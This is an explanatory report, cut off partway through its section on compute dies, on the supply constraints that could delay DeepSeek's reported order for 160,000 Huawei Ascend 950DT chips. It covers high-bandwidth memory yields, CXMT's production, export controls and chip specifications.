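# Supply shortages that could delay DeepSeek's order for 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips

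## The order, the chip and what was reported

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its iPhone app had overtaken OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Huawei, long a maker of telecommunications equipment, is also China's leading designer of AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processor packages for training or running AI models. It sells them under the name Ascend. The American company Nvidia is the dominant supplier elsewhere, but US export controls stop it from selling its most capable accelerators in China. Chinese developers that want large amounts of computing capacity therefore have few suppliers to choose from besides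 Huawei.

On 4 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. According to Bloomberg, Huawei could need more than a year to supply them because it cannot make enough. All public information about the purchase comes from anonymous sources. Anything further has to come from Huawei's published specifications and outside estimates of how many chips it can make.

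The two companies already had a working relationship. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) said the company's engineers spent the early months of 2025 getting older Ascend chips to keep up with DeepSeek's growing traffic. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek then tuned its April 2026 V4 model for the Ascend 950. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the relationship as a trade. Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove that its chips can train and run models, while DeepSeek has the models but cannot buy the computing capacity it needs.

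### Bloomberg's account, claim by claim

DeepSeek's order is for at least 160,000 chips. Outlook Business, summarising Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans gigawatt-scale computing capacity in the region, and that these chips would use only part of that power. Even so, the cluster would be very large by Chinese standards. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) compared it with a 10,000-chip Ascend cluster in Shenzhen and the 50,000 domestic chips on which the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model. The largest machine Huawei builds from the 950DT, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 of the chips into one computer. DeepSeek's order would fill between 19 and 20 of these machines.

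Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek wants the chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, wrote that DeepSeek "currently" has no plans to use them for training, which means building a model from data. But on 3 November the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek intends to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) added that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware. The accounts can both be true, because Bloomberg's sources described DeepSeek's intentions in September for chips at one site, and DeepSeek could train V5 somewhere else. But the 950DT is the chip in the 950 family that Huawei intends for training,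 so training V5 on it would draw on the same limited supply, whether DeepSeek used some of the 160,000 chips or needed more.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei might make no more than the low hundreds of thousands of 950DT chips in 2026, partly because of a shortage of components such as advanced memory. That estimate is imprecise, so DeepSeek's order could equal 80% of the year's production if Huawei makes 200,000 chips, or 40% if it makes 400,000.

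DeepSeek would not get all of them in any case. Huawei has other Chinese customers to serve and also wants to supply small quantities abroad. It is a user of its own chips, too: TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave 30 September as the date on which Huawei would start renting out Ascend 950 capacity in China, and 30 November for the rest of the world. Some 950DTs are already at work. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian-language article, described a cluster that opened in Shanghai in September with room for up to 1,024 of the chips, and another that opened in November in the southern port of Shantou to serve users overseas. (The Shantou chips stay in China. Foreign customers send in their data and get the model's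 answers back.)

The claim that has attracted the most attention is that filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year because of the shortage and competing customers. Bloomberg also reported that DeepSeek had asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to deliver faster. If that is right, DeepSeek was probably unhappy with its place in the queue, since it would otherwise have had little reason to go to the government.

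Bloomberg attributed its account to people familiar with the matter, and neither DeepSeek nor Huawei confirmed the plan. Dozens of later articles give the number 160,000, but those that give a source for it cite Bloomberg, so the repetition adds no evidence. The number of chips, their use and DeepSeek's approach to officials all depend on Bloomberg's sources.

The claims about production are better supported. Reuters, citing its own sources, reported in the same month that a shortage of advanced memory was raising the prices of Chinese accelerators, including the 950DT, according to a summary in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). The research group Epoch AI also puts 2026 output in the low hundreds of thousands, based on estimates of memory supply.

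It is not certain that DeepSeek has placed an order in the legal sense. The Next Web noted that nobody has disclosed its value, a delivery schedule or whether the companies have signed a contract. The article also lists the number of chips and the chip model as undisclosed, which is true only of official disclosure, since Bloomberg's sources gave both. Most coverage calls it an "order", but Bloomberg described a plan to deploy chips that the supplier cannot yet provide.

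### Slow delivery and late delivery

*DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), published by the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, reports that delivery of all the chips may take more than a year. Channel Insider likewise wrote about the time Huawei may need to supply the full quantity. A delivery period of more than a year doesn't by itself mean the order would be late, and no contractual delivery date is public to compare it with.

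Whether the chips arrive late depends on the delivery dates in the contract. In a hypothetical schedule where Huawei ships 10,000 chips a month from January 2027, the last of the 160,000 would arrive in April 2028. That would be on time if the contract set the same schedule, but if it required full delivery by the end of 2027, 40,000 chips would be late, by up to four months. The chips also can't be used until there is a powered hall to put them in. The Next Web, citing earlier Bloomberg reporting, gave late 2027 or early 2028 for the site's first partial operation.

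In a looser sense that doesn't depend on a contract, "delay" means that DeepSeek gets its chips later than it would if Huawei could make as many as its customers want. The reported shortage and DeepSeek's reported appeal to officials are already some evidence of this kind of delay, but there is no evidence so far of a missed deadline. It is also unclear from these accounts when the year begins. It could begin when a contract is signed, when the first chips ship, or in September 2026, when Bloomberg published its report. Those starting points could be several months apart.

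DeepSeek can put each SuperPoD to work while it waits for the next, so its capacity would grow in steps over a long delivery period. Meanwhile, it would lack only the chips that had not yet arrived.

### What is inside the package

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or a package, which is a finished product containing several joined dies. The 160,000 chips in Bloomberg's report are packages. Huawei's white paper on the 950 series describes two compute dies and two input-output dies in each package, according to the technical reference page *ascend 910*. The compute dies do the arithmetic, and the input-output dies handle traffic with other chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the compute dies.

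In the most capable accelerators, the memory next to the compute dies is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Epoch AI explains that the stacks and the compute dies sit on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon that carries dense copper wiring and does no computing. Thousands of very short wires run through it from the memory to the compute dies. Memory connected to the processor through a circuit board, as in a desktop computer, has far fewer, longer wires and moves data much more slowly.

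A package needs all of these parts. If Huawei has compute dies for 400,000 packages but fast memory for only 250,000, it can finish 250,000. It can then store the surplus dies or use them in a different product, which is possible with the 950 series.

### Prefill, decode and the two versions of the 950

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute die and different memory. The 950PR has up to 128 GB of memory, which delivers 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s). The 950DT has up to 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Xu assigned the PR to recommendation systems and to a stage of inference called prefill, and the DT to training and to the stage called decode.

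When a user sends a prompt, the model first reads it in a stage called prefill. The accelerator can process all the words of the prompt in parallel, so it uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, in a stage called decode. Each token depends on the one before, so the accelerator cannot generate them all at once. For every step, it has to read the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far.

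Each version of the 950 performs about 1 PFLOPS, or a million billion operations per second, on numbers in the 8-bit format FP8. Dividing that by the memory speed gives a rough estimate of how many operations the chip must do on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. The result is about 250 for the 950DT and about 600 for the 950PR. In FP8, a weight occupies one byte, and the model uses it for two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A prompt of 4,000 tokens therefore allows about 8,000 operations per byte, which is far above either threshold, so the 950PR's slower memory barely slows the processing of the prompt.

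In decode for a single user, the same calculation gives two operations per byte. Reading from memory then takes up nearly all of both chips' time, so the chip with faster memory generates text 2.5 times as fast. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users in one batch, since each reading of the weights then produces a token for every user. On these figures, the 950DT needs a batch of roughly 125 users before arithmetic becomes the limit, and the 950PR needs about 300. But batching doesn't reduce the memory reads for the KV cache, because each conversation has its own. The cache also grows with the length of the text, so long documents and AI agents that work for hours make the problem worse.

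So DeepSeek has a good technical reason to want the DT for a site that answers users. Selling two versions also makes sense for Huawei. Epoch AI argues that Huawei uses slower memory, which it can get in quantity, in the PR and saves scarce HBM for the DT, where speed matters most. HBM is scarce in China because Chinese factories still make too little of it and US export controls restrict imports.

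Huawei calls both kinds of memory HBM, under the names HiBL 1.0 for the PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the DT. Epoch AI doubts that the PR's memory is HBM, because the older Ascend 910C has the same 128 GB and twice the bandwidth, and a purported photograph of the PR shows memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. It infers that the PR uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory, but does not rule out that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has designed a hybrid for Huawei. Huawei has not disclosed who makes either kind or how. The photograph is weak evidence, but the bandwidth is Huawei's own figure, and it is low for true HBM. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei cannot relieve a shortage of 950DTs by moving memory over from the PR.

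Each version also comes in several grades, which differ in the number of active compute cores. The table combines the white paper's figures, as *ascend 910* gives them, with Huawei's published figures for the Atlas 650E, an inference server that holds eight 950DTs. The speed listed for each of the server's chips is the server's total speed divided by eight.

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | FP8 speed | FP4 speed |
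|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, 32 cores | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.92 PFLOPS | 1.78 PFLOPS |
| 950PR, 28 cores | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | 0.80 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS |
| 950DT, highest grade | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1.03 PFLOPS | 2.01 PFLOPS |
| 950DT in the Atlas 650E | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 0.80 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS |

The 950DT in the Atlas 650E matches the 28-core PR in arithmetic performance, which suggests that Huawei fits this server with dies that have 28 active cores. This version has a third less memory than the top version but the same memory speed. That is a sensible compromise for many inference jobs, and it lets Huawei spread a limited stock of HBM over more chips.

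### Speed beside Nvidia's chips

On paper, the 950DT does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and its memory is about as fast. It is further behind Nvidia's newer B300. In FP4, a 4-bit format that trades precision for speed, Epoch AI puts the B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. The B300's memory is only twice as fast, at 8 TB/s against 4 TB/s. Decode depends mainly on memory speed, so the 950DT is at much less of a disadvantage there than the arithmetic figures suggest. This fits with Bloomberg's report that DeepSeek wants the chip for inference while it continues to train on Nvidia hardware.

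Sources disagree about how much of the chips' specified performance DeepSeek would get in practice. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. Shan and Patel, who ran their own benchmarks on the 950PR, call the Huawei ecosystem already mature, thanks partly to DeepSeek's engineers. Their benchmarks are some evidence, but they cover only the 950PR, and nobody has yet shown in public how the 950DT performs in clusters of the size DeepSeek reportedly plans.

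An H100 runs at about 2 PFLOPS in FP8, so the 160,000 chips reported by Bloomberg would come to a little over 80,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity based on one H100's on-paper arithmetic speed) if all were of the highest grade. With the chips used in the Atlas 650E, the total would be closer to 65,000. Total memory differs more, at about 23 million GB with 144 GB per package and a little over 15 million GB with 96 GB. Published accounts of the order do not make clear which version DeepSeek would receive. CBINEWS mentions 144 GB, but as a general specification of the 950DT. The SuperPoD's total memory also implies 144 GB, whereas the server Huawei markets specifically for inference has 96 GB per package. The 96 GB version would give DeepSeek about a fifth less computing speed and reduce the amount of scarce memory Huawei has to find by a third.

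## High-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part

Each Ascend 950DT holds four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so DeepSeek's 160,000 chips need 640,000 working stacks. Epoch AI considers HBM the part that limits Huawei's output in 2026. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues), predicted that HBM would be the limit. It also noted that Beijing, in trade talks with Washington, asked for looser controls on HBM but not for more access to foreign foundries or lithography machines. If the Chinese government had thought compute dies were the tighter limit, it would probably have asked for that access too.

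Epoch AI infers that the 96 GB version of the 950DT probably has four stacks of eight DRAM dies and the 144 GB version four stacks of 12. Shorter stacks are much easier to make. The 96 GB version is unlikely to be a 144 GB chip with one failed stack, because such a chip would have 108 GB and a memory bandwidth of 3 TB/s, and Huawei lists both versions at 4 TB/s.

### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

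Production begins with a wafer of DRAM, which contains hundreds of dies, each with billions of cells. Each cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to the wires that read and write it. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, says that dies for HBM are larger than those for ordinary memory and have to meet stricter requirements, so fewer of them work.

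Before cutting up the wafer, the manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes in it and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power between the layers of the finished stack. They are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep, according to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025). The manufacturer also glues the wafer to a stiff carrier, without which it might not survive grinding, and grinds down the back of the wafer until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick, roughly the thickness of a fine human hair. The manufacturer tests the dies, cuts the wafer apart and throws away the dies that failed.

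Manufacturers stack the good dies on a base die, which routes data between the stack and the accelerator. Samsung and the American company Micron bond the dies one at a time with heat and pressure, using a film between the layers. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with an epoxy compound. Zakaria writes that SK Hynix's method is faster and carries heat away better, but copes less well with dies that warp, and thinner dies warp more easily. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method, though Wang and colleagues consider that unsettled. CXMT may also have trouble getting a suitable epoxy, because SK Hynix developed its compound over several years with a Japanese supplier that sells it to nobody else. The stack gets a final test after bonding, when a single bad connection can ruin all of it.

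US export controls restrict tools for etching and filling the vias, but the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura sell their own etchers. AMEC advertises vias as narrow as 1 micrometre, which is finer than HBM currently needs. Zakaria says the controls don't restrict bonding machines for HBM. Patel and colleagues say the controls do restrict some advanced bonding machines, but that older ones can do the job more slowly without adding much cost. So the lack of a particular machine probably doesn't stop CXMT from stacking memory. It struggles to do every step reliably, although Wang and colleagues suspect that limited equipment also lowers its yields on the wafer.

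### Why losses grow with each layer

A stack works only if every layer works and every bond holds. If each layer has a 95% chance of being added successfully, an eight-layer stack has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of working.

| Success per layer | Eight-layer stacks that work | Twelve-layer stacks that work |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

This is also why manufacturers test the dies before they stack them. Suppose only 35% of the dies on a wafer work. If a manufacturer stacked them untested, only about one in 4,400 eight-die stacks would work. Testing first lets it discard the faulty 65% and build stacks only from working dies.

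The 35% comes from Wang and colleagues, who use it in their model of CXMT's eight-die HBM3, the generation before the current HBM3E. They assume that 70% of the stacks then survive assembly, or a little under 96% per layer. The overall yield is therefore about 25%, so CXMT would have to make about 33 dies to get one working stack, when a perfect process would need eight.

Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle for CXMT's HBM, but their own figures show larger losses at the wafer stage. Each stacking failure still wastes more than a single wafer defect, because it destroys eight good dies on which the manufacturer has already done most of the work. Taller stacks also fail more often. At the same success rate per layer, just under 60% of 12-die stacks would survive assembly, and each working stack would take about 59 dies. These figures are SemiAnalysis's modelling assumptions,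 which CXMT has not confirmed.

### The stock from before the US controls

On 2 December 2024, the US Commerce Department announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), a Japanese-language article from すまほん!!, explains that the controls cover memory made in other countries with American technology as well as memory made in the United States. They can therefore stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling advanced HBM to Chinese customers.

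Chinese companies expected the controls and bought heavily before they took effect. Patel and colleagues estimate that China accumulated 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung shipped about 7 million of those in the month between the announcement and the compliance date.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei. After subtracting what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025, it estimates that about 2.8 million were left at the start of 2026, and it expects Huawei to use them up during the year. Patel and colleagues had expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025.

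Who is right makes little difference to DeepSeek's order, because the old stacks don't fit the 950DT. Most are HBM2E, an earlier generation, and hold 16 GB each. The 96 GB version of the 950DT needs four stacks that each hold 24 GB and deliver 1 TB/s. Epoch AI therefore assigns the remaining stock to the older Ascend 910C. The stock has helped Huawei keep total Ascend production up in 2026, but memory for the 950DT has to come from another source.

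### CXMT, XMC and Huawei's share

CXMT is the most important of the possible Chinese sources. It is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but it has used very little of its capacity for HBM. The table shows Wang and colleagues' estimates of capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. The last column shows the share of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI assumes Huawei receives during the year.

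| End of year | All DRAM, wafer starts a month | HBM, wafer starts a month | Huawei's assumed share of the HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 65% |

Much of the sixfold rise during 2026 comes too late for chips delivered that year. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the rate of 30,000 only in December and that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. Accelerators finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026.

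If CXMT started 5,000 HBM wafers a month until the end of 2025, then raised that rate by the same amount each month to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, about 110,000 wafers would go into accelerators finished in 2026. That is less than a third of the 360,000 wafers that a full year at 30,000 a month would provide. In Epoch AI's model, the two timing assumptions reduce the 2026 estimate by a factor of four. If the rate keeps rising by the same amount, about 385,000 wafers would go into accelerators finished in 2027, three and a half times the 2026 total. Memory should become much less scarce during 2027 if CXMT keeps to this path, but a wafer started in December 2026 will not be in a finished accelerator until about May.

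Huawei will have to share the increase with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which are all making more of their own accelerators. Epoch AI therefore lowers Huawei's share each year. Alibaba is particularly well placed because its cloud business is a major customer of CXMT and owns nearly 4% of it, according to Wang and colleagues. Huawei's supply would still grow, though more slowly, because 65% of 100,000 wafers is almost three times as much as 75% of 30,000. The shares are Epoch AI's assumptions, and they could change quickly if the government decided to favour one chip designer.

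The larger doubt is whether CXMT will move that many wafers to HBM. Ordinary DRAM has been in such short supply that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and HBM earns very little at CXMT's yields. About 99% of the company's 2025 revenue came from ordinary products, and the plan in its stock-market prospectus for spending 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues think it would make commercial sense for CXMT to put ordinary DRAM first, but their forecast of 30,000 wafers assumes that the government will push it towards HBM. That is plausible given the importance Beijing attaches to domestic AI chips, but it means the forecast depends partly on politics.

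XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, is also starting to produce HBM. Epoch AI assumes XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. On those assumptions, XMC would provide about 12% of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM in 2026, not enough to make up for a serious delay at CXMT.

Another domestic source may eventually become available. In July, Li (2026) wrote in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* that Huawei was working with the Chinese government and the DRAM maker SwaySure on a new memory plant in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays broader claims that Huawei is building and running DRAM plants through a joint venture with SwaySure, and notes that Huawei denies them. New memory plants take years to build and reach good yields, so a project at this stage is unlikely to help much with an order that DeepSeek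 wants filled in 2027.

### CXMT's start in HBM3E

The most advanced accelerators of 2025 used HBM3E memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have since begun mass-producing its successor, HBM4. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported at the end of August 2026 that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. These were trial runs, known as risk production, which take place before a manufacturer has settled the final product and its process. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* added that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were evaluating the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests went well.

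The first figures on quality came two months later, when Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *China’s CXMT will make AI memory despite yields as low as 20%*). One source expected limited production to begin by late December. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than like its HBM3E. CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard design and an update that should raise the yield.

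The weak test results fit what outsiders know about CXMT's manufacturing process. Zakaria judged in late 2025 that the DRAM process CXMT was using was good enough for HBM up to HBM3, but that later generations would need a finer one. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to make most of its 2026 output with the same process.

The reported yield is also close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues had modelled in June. The agreement is encouraging, but their figure was for eight-layer HBM3, and Reuters' was for HBM3E. It is also unclear whether Reuters' sources were counting finished stacks, dies or the combined result of all steps. If only 25% of finished stacks worked, and CXMT had already discarded most of its dies before stacking, the overall yield would be far lower.

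Volume production does not appear to have begun. In *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, a Tom's Hardware feature of 25 November, Downing (2026) stated that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) agreed on 7 December, describing the output as limited and saying that CXMT still had to turn samples into volume orders. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and its yield figures match those from Reuters, so it is weak evidence that the limited production expected in October has started.

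CXMT could still be close to a large increase in production. A company that has solved the main problems in a trial run can expand within months if it already has wafer lines and stacking equipment. But CXMT's customers first have to approve the memory for use in their accelerators, and the updated design suggests that CXMT was not satisfied with the original in October.

### Illegally imported memory

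Some foreign HBM still reaches China in breach of the controls, as news organisations and analysts have repeatedly reported. Wang and colleagues say that some Chinese companies still get HBM3 from foreign suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

The clearest sign of scarcity is the price. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen chip broker who told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit means one stack, the memory for one 950DT would cost $16,000 at that price, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the entire accelerator. The memory for all 160,000 chips would cost about $2.6 billion. One broker's quote is not a market average, but Reuters' sources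 also said that HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much HBM is smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM could be enough for 80,000 of the 950DTs made in 2026, but calls the estimate highly speculative. Those chips would take 320,000 stacks, half of what DeepSeek's order needs. Epoch AI started from unusual rises in the revenue of two companies that allegedly take part in the trade, treated the excess as HBM sales at $15 per gigabyte, and assumed that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei.

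The price is a particular weakness of this method. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which matches the broker's price a year earlier but not the recent one. If the two companies had charged $4,000 a stack, the same revenue would represent fewer than 30,000 stacks instead of 320,000. That is an extreme case, since intermediaries inside China probably keep much of the increase. The method may also miss some suppliers, which would make the true volume higher. The Information also found the full extent of the trade unclear, and Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that The Information's report contained no shipment volumes or seizures.

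Huawei can hardly rely on smuggled memory when planning production, whatever the volume. Supply could fall sharply if South Korea or the United States enforced the rules more strictly, and a buyer in an illegal market has little recourse if the memory is damaged. The rise in price suggests that much less memory gets through than Chinese companies want.

### What is inside the 950DT

Xu called the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0 memory proprietary, but Huawei may design it and have another firm make it, as it does with its compute dies.

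There is good evidence that Huawei designs HBM. In November, すまほん!! reported that the draft programme of ISSCC 2027, a leading chip design conference, lists a Huawei paper on a custom HBM with 4,096 data lines. That is twice as many as in the HBM4 standard. The design joins five whole wafers directly before they are cut into dies, rather than stacking sorted dies. But the paper's title doesn't mention HiZQ 2.0, and the paper could just as well describe memory for a later accelerator.

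Epoch AI infers the origin of HiZQ 2.0 by elimination. A chip with 4 TB/s needs memory of the HBM3 class or better, which excludes the old stock. In Epoch AI's model, the remaining sources are CXMT and XMC, which could supply enough for about 240,000 of the 96 GB chips in 2026, and smuggled memory. The reasoning is sound as long as Huawei has no other source, which is hard to confirm because Huawei has been secretive about its suppliers.

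Other reports suggest that CXMT is the supplier. Zuhair reported in *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3. However, a standard HBM3 stack reaches only about 0.8 TB/s, so four would give the 950DT around 3.3 TB/s instead of 4 TB/s. Wang and colleagues say that Huawei and CXMT will have a custom, non-standard HBM that makes up the difference. If they are right, Huawei's name for the memory and Epoch AI's inference are both correct, since Huawei would have designed HiZQ 2.0 and CXMT would make it. They give no evidence for this, though SemiAnalysis has followed both companies closely for years.

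Downing is more cautious and says only that Huawei ships its own HBM from an unnamed source. This seems to conflict with the finding that no Chinese maker produces HBM in volume. The Shanghai cluster that opened in September needed about 4,000 stacks at most, which a trial line could supply. But 240,000 chips need 960,000 stacks, and it is hard to see how CXMT and XMC could deliver that many in 2026 without anyone calling it volume production. Either they are making more HBM than outsiders can see, perhaps because a custom product for one customer is hard to spot in the market, or Huawei is using more foreign memory than Epoch AI estimates or will make fewer 950DTs.

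The memory in the Shanghai cluster is unlikely to be the HBM3E that CXMT began making on a trial basis around August. With a five-month lag, the DRAM wafers for the cluster's memory would have had to enter production by about April. Also, the chip designers reported to be testing CXMT's HBM3E are T-Head and Cambricon, not Huawei.

The case for foreign memory rests mainly on what Huawei has reportedly told its customers. Stan, citing The Information, writes that Huawei has asked some of them to find HBM themselves and has said that its next chip, the 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. That would be an odd plan if Huawei expected plenty of Chinese HBM in early 2027, but this is only indirect evidence about the 950DT.

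The most plausible main source of the 950DT's memory is a custom Huawei design with dies from CXMT, probably supplemented by some foreign memory. The evidence for this is circumstantial. A teardown, in which engineers open a chip and examine its parts, would settle the question. Teardowns showed that the Ascend 910C contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### How much memory 160,000 chips need

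The number of stacks a manufacturer has to start is the number of working stacks it needs divided by the yield. The table shows this number for the 640,000 stacks in DeepSeek's order. It uses eight dies per stack and treats the reported yields as overall yields.

| Overall yield | Stacks to start | DRAM dies to make |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 million | 25.6 million |
| 25% | 2.56 million | 20.5 million |
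| 30% | 2.13 million | 17.1 million |
| 70% (SK Hynix) | 0.91 million | 7.3 million |

To get the same number of working stacks as SK Hynix, a manufacturer with a 25% yield has to make enough dies for 2.8 times as many stacks. It discards the dies that fail on the wafer before assembly. If yield is split between dies and assembly as Wang and colleagues assume, CXMT would make about 21 million dies, of which a little over 7 million would be good. It would assemble those into about 914,000 stacks, of which 640,000 would work.

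Higher yields would therefore speed up delivery as much as new production lines. Going from 25% to 50% doubles the output of the same wafers without CXMT giving up any profitable ordinary DRAM. Improvements on that scale are common when a manufacturer learns a new process, but their timing is very hard to predict from outside. In late 2025, Zakaria cited experts who thought CXMT's HBM3 yield would not get above 40% until the second half of 2026.

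The order would require more DRAM if DeepSeek chose the 144 GB version of the chip. It would still need 640,000 stacks, but each would have 12 dies instead of eight. On the assumptions of Wang and colleagues, with the same success rate per layer, the order would then need about 37 million dies instead of 21 million, which is almost 80% more DRAM production for 50% more memory. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that Huawei ships in 2026 to be the 96 GB version, partly because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-die stacks.

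These figures use yields for standard HBM3 or HBM3E, and HiZQ 2.0 may be neither. A custom design could have a better yield, for instance if Huawei used a wider connection to get the necessary speed from slower dies that are easier to make. The yield could be worse if HiZQ 2.0 uses bonded wafers like the memory in Huawei's conference paper, because the manufacturer can't sort out the bad dies before stacking, and one bad die can spoil the good ones above and below it. With five layers and 90% good dies on each wafer, only 59% of the stacks would work even if every bond held, and with 35% good dies almost none would. Such a design needs either very good wafers or many spare circuits to replace faulty ones. If Huawei uses some finished stacks from Samsung or SK Hynix, CXMT's yield doesn't affect that part of the supply, which is limited by how many stacks Huawei and its customers can find and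 afford.

In every case, the order requires at least 640,000 working stacks. The actual number is higher because Huawei's assembly partners lose some good stacks when they join the memory to the compute dies.

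## Compute dies, packaging and system assembly

Besides memory, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips need 320,000 working compute dies, two for each package. SMIC makes these dies on its N+3 process, according to Epoch AI. Other firms then join the dies to the memory and build the packages into computers that fill rows of cabinets. A shortage at any of these stages could delay the order, even if Huawei had enough memory.

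### Printing fine lines with older machines

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, or millionths of a millimetre). Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and SMIC can't buy them. SMIC uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which work at 193 nm. The best of these, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

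A single DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and measured wires only 32.5 nm apart. SMIC achieves this spacing by multi-patterning. It prints a row of lines, coats both sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the original lines. Two strips of film remain for every line, which halves the spacing. Doing this twice divides the spacing by four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC starts with lines 128 nm apart and ends with transistor fins, the thin ridges that carry the current, 32 nm apart.

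N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than N6, a comparable process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. But SMIC needs more masks and steps to do it, and every pattern has to line up with those beneath it. That raises the cost and gives each die more chances to fail.

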